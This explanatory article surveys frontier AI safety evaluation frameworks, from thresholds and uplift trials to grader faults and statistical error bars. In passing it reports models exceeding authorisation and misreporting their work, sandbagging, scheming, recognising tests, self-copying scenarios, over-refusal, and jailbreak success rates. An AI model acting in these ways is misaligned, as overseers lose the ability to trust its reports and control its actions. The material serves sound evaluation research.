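# Safety evaluation frameworks for frontier AI: what makes them rigorous, why they need constant revision, and what they cost to run

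## What is a safety evaluation framework, and which decisions depend on it?

A safety evaluation framework is the standing set of rules under which a company or government tests advanced AI models for serious dangers and acts on the results. The rules specify which tests a model must take, how hard the testers must try, what action each result requires, and who checks the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

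The best-known decision that depends on a safety evaluation framework is whether to release a model to the public, but earlier decisions depend on it too. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review between each stage and the next. A model must pass one review before employees may use it for practical work, and another before people outside the company may use it. Ratings also affect who gets access. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical" under its framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company at first released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

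A developer can also delay a model without a test prompting it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive called the delay a proactive step and said no particular safety risk was behind it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

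### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra in the autumn of 2026. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models that are no more than a year behind the best scores on broad benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead requires a model to outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

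A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous when testers try to get the best performance out of it. Testers might hide a string of text inside a computer system and see whether the model can break in and retrieve it. A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it. For example, a biologist might try to persuade the finished product to explain how to grow a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places capability testing before the developer adds protections and safeguard testing afterward, with safeguard tests repeated whenever the protections, the training data or the model's tools change.

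An *alignment evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, testers might set a task that the model can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and watch whether it stops and asks. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such tendencies propensities and distinguishes them from capabilities, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct. The company's head of safety systems said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

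*Red teaming* is a search, by people or programs, for failures in a model or its safeguards. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes start with only a goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model can get towards achieving it (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*).

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by training it further on practice questions from the field being tested. It also includes work on the *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. A simple scaffold lets the model run a command, read the error message and try again. Every step uses *tokens*, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Testers usually cap the total, for example at a million tokens for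 one hacking exercise.

A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which stronger protections or a halt become mandatory. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind wrote one in 2025 to argue that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly working against the people who oversee them. Engineers in other industries have long relied on safety cases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether they suit a technology that changes this fast.

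### One model, from threat to decision

Suppose a company has nearly finished training a model. Its staff and outside biologists describe how it could lead to harm, such as someone with a basic scientific education using the model to grow and spread a known pathogen. The wording matters because testing whether a model can help build a weapon is different from testing whether it can help steal one. OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: the causal path to harm is plausible, tests can measure the relevant capability, the harm would be severe, the outcome could not be achieved with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

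Then the company chooses its tests, and the sensible order runs from cheap to dear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) starts with plain comparison. If M scored consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the company had judged safe without safeguards, the matter could end there. M scores higher. So the testers look for a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers, and settle on troubleshooting: knowing what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. If M gets past every bottleneck that anyone can name, the company can still run an *uplift study*. In this controlled trial novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the real steps, some with M's help and some with web search only, and the gap between the groups is a measure of what the model adds. (Real programmes are messier, and developers often run these tests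 in parallel.)

How much effort testers should spend depends on the attacker in the threat scenario. The Forum advises working out what that attacker could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. M's testers reason that attackers could get around most refusals with a *jailbreak* (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or a little retraining, so they test a version with most of its refusals trained out. They also give it a scaffold and a large token allowance. Time also limits how much testing is possible. The AI Security Institute works in tiers: automated tests that take a few days, then one to two weeks of manual elicitation and some expert red teaming, then several weeks for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

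Suppose, to use invented numbers, that virology specialists average 45 per cent on the troubleshooting questions, and the company has set its threshold at 35 to leave a margin for error. M scores 24 with plain prompts and 38 with the scaffold and the larger allowance. The company has to compare the 38 with its threshold, since that score is closer to what a determined attacker would get. Expert performance is a common yardstick, but using it means assuming that help well short of expert level leaves a novice harmless enough.

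Crossing the threshold triggers what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment, a response that the company promised before it knew the result. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model at the High level in biology needs security against theft, and it also needs safeguards against misuse before any outside release. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. An example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows why theft and misuse need separate responses. A developer that cannot stop users from getting help with bioweapons must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the developer cannot keep thieves away from the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), it should secure them as well as it can and train no more models of that kind until its security improves.

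M's company chooses to add monitoring and refusals. Its red team then attacks the protected version, and someone writes an analysis of the remaining risk, or a safety case. If the protections fail, the company delays the release. People still decide whether to release M, whatever the score. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

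Last, the company publishes its result and outsiders check it. This step is often limited in practice. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers read Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming alongside the company's framework and the published description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, but still could not tell whether the case had played a part in the decision to deploy or was only a piece of research. Governments can be less open than companies. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework by August 2026 and kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains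 hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A model that performs a dangerous task during testing has shown that it is capable of it. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, which leaves little doubt that the model can find serious flaws. When testers make a *rule-out claim*, they infer that a model lacks a capability because they saw it fail. Grey and Segerie argue that evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

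Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, partly for logical reasons. Testers need only one working method to show that a capability is present, but to show that it is absent they would have to know that every method fails, including those they haven't thought of, and they have tried only a handful. A low score therefore always has other possible explanations. The prompts may have been poor, or the model may have refused when it could have answered, or underperformed on purpose (*sandbagging*). The tasks may also have missed the skill in question. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a weak result in one area is no reassurance about the others. Or the method that works may not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails with today's tools may pass the same test with later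 ones, and that an attacker might combine two models that each fail alone.

A claim that a model has a capability can also be wrong. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the testers may have tuned their prompts on the same tasks they later scored. The AI Security Institute guards against the second mistake by keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks. Success on a harmless stand-in task also doesn't by itself show that the model could cause real harm. But a sceptic can look for these errors in the finished results, which can't show whether a method nobody tried would have worked.

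One way to cope is to make a narrower claim. The Forum recommends testing against a specific adversary, such as someone who has stolen the weights but has little data or computing power for retraining, rather than one with unlimited means. If the company's guess about the adversary is right, a good set of tests can support the claim that "nobody with these tools and this budget could get M to do it", with a margin for better techniques and a date after which the company must test again.

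The other way to handle an inconclusive test is to treat the doubt as reason enough to act. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did so again in August 2026 when, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber security. Although OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical at that point, it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. Acting this cautiously produces false alarms, which METR was already worrying about in 2023. The approach also fits the AI Security Institute's view that the science is too young for independent tests to certify any system as safe.

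### Where the frameworks came from

The idea is only a few years old. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was called ARC Evals until December 2023, proposed responsible scaling policies. Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough and presented them as a first step, useful partly as practice for regulation. Because careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, it also suggested an escape clause. A developer that had exhausted its other options could continue if it openly told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

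According to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, Anthropic published the first company policy in September 2023, with four "AI Safety Levels". The levels borrow from the containment rules of biological laboratories. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed that December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one and be ready to pause. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been building its testing team since November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

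All twelve documents provide for some protections at release, some form of accountability and some procedure for updates. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when it tests, which is the most troubling of these figures because a rule-out claim depends on such testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies setting thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, even as laws in the EU and California begin to require frameworks. The frameworks also keep changing. OpenAI was rewriting its own by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

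M's company would face four questions about its result. The first is what makes the test good, and in particular whether its virology questions measure what holds an attacker back or only something similar. The second is how effort changes the result, since a score that rose from 24 to 38 with better tools might have risen further with another month's work. The third is how long the test stays good as models and tools improve. The fourth is who is in charge of the test, which means choosing the figure of 35 and deciding who may see how the result was reached.

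## What must a test show before its result can support a safety claim?

The invented model M scored 38 per cent on its virology troubleshooting questions. Suppose it had scored 20, well below the company's threshold of 35. The company would like to conclude that M gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen, but that conclusion depends on several steps. The company started with a *threat model* (an account of who might cause harm and how), in which a beginner grows and spreads a known virus. It inferred that M would need to be able to coach the beginner through failed experiments. It then tested M on written questions as a *proxy task*, a harmless stand-in for that coaching. Finally, it would have to infer from M's score how much M would help a real novice.

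*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists, for example, ask whether people who score high on an extraversion questionnaire are more outgoing. Consistent scores aren't enough, because M could score 20 every time on questions that have little to do with what holds an attacker back.

The company's reasoning can break at any step. The threat model may leave out a likelier attacker, perhaps a trained technician who wants M for planning. The company may have picked the wrong capability if beginners mostly fail for some reason other than poor troubleshooting. Written questions are a bad proxy if M does poorly on exam-style text but well when a user sends a photograph of a failed culture. The score may be wrong because the grader marked good answers as bad or counted refusals as ignorance. The claim may also be broader than the score supports.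 A model that answers 60 per cent of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, but the score may not predict how well the model handles attackers' problems, which don't come from the set.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing results, many of them strong, without explaining why those results indicate safety, especially for biological threats. The post also shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures are legitimate, but the 0.72 better reflects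 what a user could do by running the model several times and keeping the best output, so a claim about that user has to start from that figure.

### The assumptions behind a rule-out claim

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. Three of the assumptions concern an existing model. The others concern its successors, because companies also use tests as an early warning. Companies look for a *precursor capability*, a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and continue training if they don't find it.

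| Assumption | Verdict of Barnett and Thiergart | What a checker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every route to harm | Perhaps defensible for human attackers, much harder for a model acting on its own | Have separate teams list routes, then compare the lists |
| A model that fails the proxy would fail at the real thing | Perhaps defensible for human attackers, unclear for a model acting on its own | Look for someone who fails the proxy and manages the real task |
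| Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps defensible for human attackers if testers have better access than they do, unclear for a model acting on its own | Have a second team try to beat the score |
| The precursor must come before the dangerous ability | Nobody can justify this rigorously at present | Look at the order in which past models gained abilities |
| The gap between them is long enough for a test to fall inside it | Nobody can justify this robustly | Measure how far scores rose between past tests |
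| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Feasible if developers report honestly | Inspect training records |
| Forecasts based on tests are accurate | No track record yet | Publish forecasts and score them |

Most of these checks can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true. If a second team beats M's score, the company knows that its first attempt at elicitation fell short, but if the second team also fails, that is only weak evidence that the first attempt was good enough. Of the seven, only the tracking of what goes into training could be largely verified by an inspector reading records.

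The elicitation assumption has failed in practice. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the *buffer overflow* flaws, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Barnett and Thiergart report that a later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, and the model then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

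For misuse by people, though, testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, even if they don't find its true limit. They can have advantages over an attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training. The safety claim therefore also depends on the company's security, because someone who steals the weights can do the same retraining as the testers.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They also think many assumptions can't be justified well today, so a strict version of the rule would stop much frontier work immediately. The disclosure requirement is useful even to someone who rejects the halt, because biologists could dispute a written assumption such as "we assume that beginners fail because they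 cannot troubleshoot."

### Testing one claim twice

The cheapest evidence for the claim "this model does not materially help a novice make a pathogen" comes from automatically graded question sets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Question sets let anyone compare scores across companies and years, and outsiders can usually read sample questions.

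A model's low quiz score supports the safety claim if the questions cover knowledge that a novice would need and couldn't easily find elsewhere. A high score doesn't refute the claim, because the novice still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, and have the practical skill to keep cells alive. Frontier models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Quizzes therefore can't settle whether the strongest models are safe, and the remaining option is to observe people attempting the work.

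Hong and colleagues did that between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had ordinary web resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, with chatbots blocked. (This is close to the baseline in OpenAI's "High" threshold, a novice with the tools of 2021.) The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

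Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model *reverse genetics*, building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to.

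Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

Other measures suggested a benefit from AI help. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

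If 6.6 per cent is the right base rate, the top of the interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a model that would have let half of these novices, or even a quarter, finish in eight weeks, but it is no evidence against a doubling. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from that base. Whether this trial supports the claim depends on what "materially" means. A company could cite the result if it had defined the word beforehand as at least a tripling, but not if it had defined it as a doubling.

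The result is also specific to the people and models tested. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences and reagents. A newer model that gets those right might remove the obstacle where many participants got stuck. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some training, or a partner. Because more than nine in ten people in each group failed, the main outcome was unlikely to detect partial help. The trial provides strong evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in a real laboratory for the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that the gap will persist.

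### Faulty tasks and graders

Tests often don't work as intended. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, is a set of 500 programming problems that uses automatic tests to check a model's solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose those problems for their high failure rate. The audit, released in February 2026, also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lowered scores while the exposure raised them, so nobody could work out the correct score from the reported one.

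Graders can also pass agents that should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of the customers' requests were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the rules did not allow to be changed. The right outcome was to leave the booking records alone, so an agent that did nothing passed.

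Before they run a real model, testers can check the grader with little effort by submitting solutions they know to be correct, which it should accept, and empty ones, which it should reject. In a dangerous-capability test, rejecting correct solutions is the more worrying fault, because it can make a capable model look harmless. In a test of safe conduct, accepting empty answers is more worrying, because a model can then score well without doing anything useful.

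### Refusals, conversations and actions

In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic wrote that many existing evaluation suites were poor indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. On 13 November 2026 it published recommendations for building better ones, in which it criticized the *refusal rate*, the share of risky requests that a model turns down. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly but leave a person in crisis without support. For such users, Anthropic wrote, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks researchers who study users' wellbeing to do the same.

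Anthropic's other main criticism was of tests that use a single prompt, because people tend to extract harmful material by escalating their requests gradually. In an example that Business Standard describes, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the purpose. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

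Tests that use only single prompts can miss weaknesses that appear in conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and then with conversations that adapted to the model's replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, and conversations between 8 and 88 per cent. The two methods also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on the single-prompt scores could have chosen a model that was more vulnerable in conversation than an alternative.

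Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply is sensible, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. If a model gives a bad reply on 2 per cent of its turns, independently each time, it will fail about 10 per cent of five-turn conversations and 33 per cent of twenty-turn ones. The failure rate therefore means little unless testers also report the number of turns. The timing of the evidence matters too. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, the judge assesses each reply only against what the model could have known at that turn. The benchmark doesn't count generic warnings or empty refusals as handling a risk successfully, and it scores helpfulness separately.

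A model's answers in conversation may be a poor guide to what it does with tools. One widely cited questionnaire asks the model to imagine it is a babysitter and to choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that inferring an agent's conduct from such answers requires assuming both that the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

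A model running as an agent in a scaffold sees different information and has more possible actions than a model answering a questionnaire. In a questionnaire, an evaluator might tell the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead see lunch plans in a chat channel, a fire-safety policy, an email about a new model version and a folder of deployment files, and would have to work out for itself that it had a choice. It could also take thousands of different actions, most of them harmless on their own, rather than just answer yes or no.

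Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, with no jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that this evidence is preliminary and that the size of the gap between chat and agentic behavior is unknown. The evidence is still reason enough not to base a claim about agents on a questionnaire, though the answers may carry some information.

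A safety test can let the model act instead of only asking it questions. *SayDo* (2026) compares a model's answers about hazardous tasks with its actions when it controls a simulated robot over many steps. The simulator tracks, for instance, which substance went into which container, so the test can score what happened. The chat answers have no such record, so another AI model has to grade them against a rubric. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks, which would show whether a model avoids harm only by refusing to work.

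The less likely a test is to catch a bad model, the less a clean result shows, as Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues about alignment evaluations. Suppose testers put the chance that a model is hiding a tendency to deceive at 10 per cent, and their test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch nine in ten such models, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would catch only two in ten, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Testers rarely know which detection rate is closer to the truth, and the rate would be lower for a model that recognises tests.

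### What government institutes ask testers to write down

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside testers called *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* recommends that testers begin by stating why they are running a test, exactly what it is meant to measure, and what it leaves out. If the ability has several parts, they should measure each separately, and they should explain how the tasks relate to real uses. Under this guidance, M's company would have to write down why troubleshooting questions bear on a novice's chances before it saw the score.

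The guidance then tries to stop testers from fooling themselves. They should divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap: two to five questions for exploration, then, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished adjusting, and they should record every setting they tried and discarded. If an AI model grades the answers, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

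Reports should state the uncertainty in the result, whether safeguards were on, and any sign in the transcripts that the model suspected a test. Testers should keep complete logs of the model's work and the grader's, and record the model version, the provider and the version of the test code. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so testers should first run a small sample and compare its results with published scores. They should also read transcripts, especially of failures, to find misunderstood instructions, hidden refusals and cheating, such as finding the answer file in the test environment.

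With records like these, an outsider could check most of the steps from M's tasks to its score. The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, trials with human participants and tests of what models tend to do, and it gives no advice on how to interpret a result.

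## How many tasks and repeated runs does a result need?

Even a well-built test gives a somewhat different score each time. Suppose M's 38 per cent came from 100 virology questions. With another 100 from the same source, or the same 100 asked again, M might have scored 33 or 43. *Sampling error* is the part of a score that comes from this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. M's score is then an estimate of what the company wants to know, the share of the whole supply that M would get right.

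The *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a success rate p on n independent questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For M that comes to 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a *95 per cent confidence interval*, here from 28.5 to 47.5. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The company's threshold of 35 lies inside M's interval, so the company can't tell from this test whether M's true rate is above or below it. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions. The company would need just over 1,000 questions for an interval around 38 to exclude 35.

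A cautious company would compare its threshold with the top of the interval instead of the score. A model that scored 20 on 100 questions would still pass, since its interval ends at about 28, but one that scored 30 would not. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, because a safe model is more likely to pass when the interval is narrow.

### Why 1,000 runs may be worth only 250

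The formula requires independent questions, so it doesn't apply if testers run each question several times and count every run as a new question. Repeats average out the randomness in M's answers, but they give no information about questions outside the test.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Here, 100 questions asked ten times each are as informative as 250 questions asked once, and no number of repeats could make them more informative than 300. A tester who counted all 1,000 runs as separate questions would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the real one is 3.2. Some testers try to remove the randomness by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the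 part of the error that repeats don't reduce.

Different questions can be related too. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error tripled. Survey statisticians estimate how much the variance (the square of the standard error) grows with the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source.

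Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this kind of calculation predicts real results. One test used school maths problems made by changing details in templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. The correlation was about 0.74, which makes the factor 7.7, so those 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones.

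The loss of precision depends on how similar the related tasks are. In the coding test SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project have a correlation of only about 0.04, but forty tasks from two projects still give only about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Qiu predicted the loss for a typical system from the public results of ten earlier ones, so a team can often estimate how much precision a cheaper selection of tasks would lose before running any of them. M's company could do the same with its older models. If its test has ten questions about each of ten laboratory procedures, those 100 questions may provide far less evidence than 100 unrelated ones would.

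A body of evidence can have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from a single METR programme, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Those results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52.

### Telling two models apart

When M's testers compare it with an older model, both scores contain sampling error, so the comparison needs more data than either score does alone. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. They also want a good chance of noticing one that does. That second chance is the test's *power*, and 80 per cent is the common target. If each model gets its own independent questions, each needs

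n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / gap²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. For success rates near 50 per cent and a gap of 5 points, n is about 1,570 questions per model. A 10-point gap needs only about 390, because the gap enters as a square.

With 100 questions per model, the smallest gap between two models' scores that testers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 20 points. A company that reports "no significant difference from the previous model" on such a test has shown very little, because the new model could be much more capable and still get that result.

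Testers can use fewer questions if they give both models the same ones and compare the results question by question, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. In Miller's case of evenly varying difficulty, if the two models' chances of success across questions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the requirement from 1,570 questions to about 1,310. If each model also answers every question ten times, about 370 questions are enough, though each model needs 3,700 runs. That can be worthwhile when experts have to write the questions and each run is cheap.

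### Small tests and clean results

Miller's error bars rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Specialised tests are often too small for the theorem to apply. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a model that fails all 20 questions on a test gets a standard error of zero, even though 20 questions can't establish its success rate exactly. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

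Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, both run from 0 to about 16 per cent. Their simulations gave the Bayesian method some advantage, because they drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. The Wilson interval also did well without that assumption.

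Safety testers hope to see no failures, but a clean result only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the model could still fail 1 per cent of the time, which would mean 100,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

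The 3/n bound is optimistic unless the runs are independent, the prompts resemble real use, and the grader catches every failure. If the 300 runs were 30 prompts tried ten times each, and repeats of a prompt nearly always gave the same result, the bound would be closer to 10 per cent than to 1. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, who look for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random.

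### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour. One prompt might do so once in a million attempts and another once in ten thousand. Both would almost certainly look harmless in a single run, but the second is a much worse sign.

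The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical batch of 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical batch of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about 2.7, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.8, or a probability of 1.7 per cent. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

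A test of the method used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit those instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

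Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but isn't what a developer cares about. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

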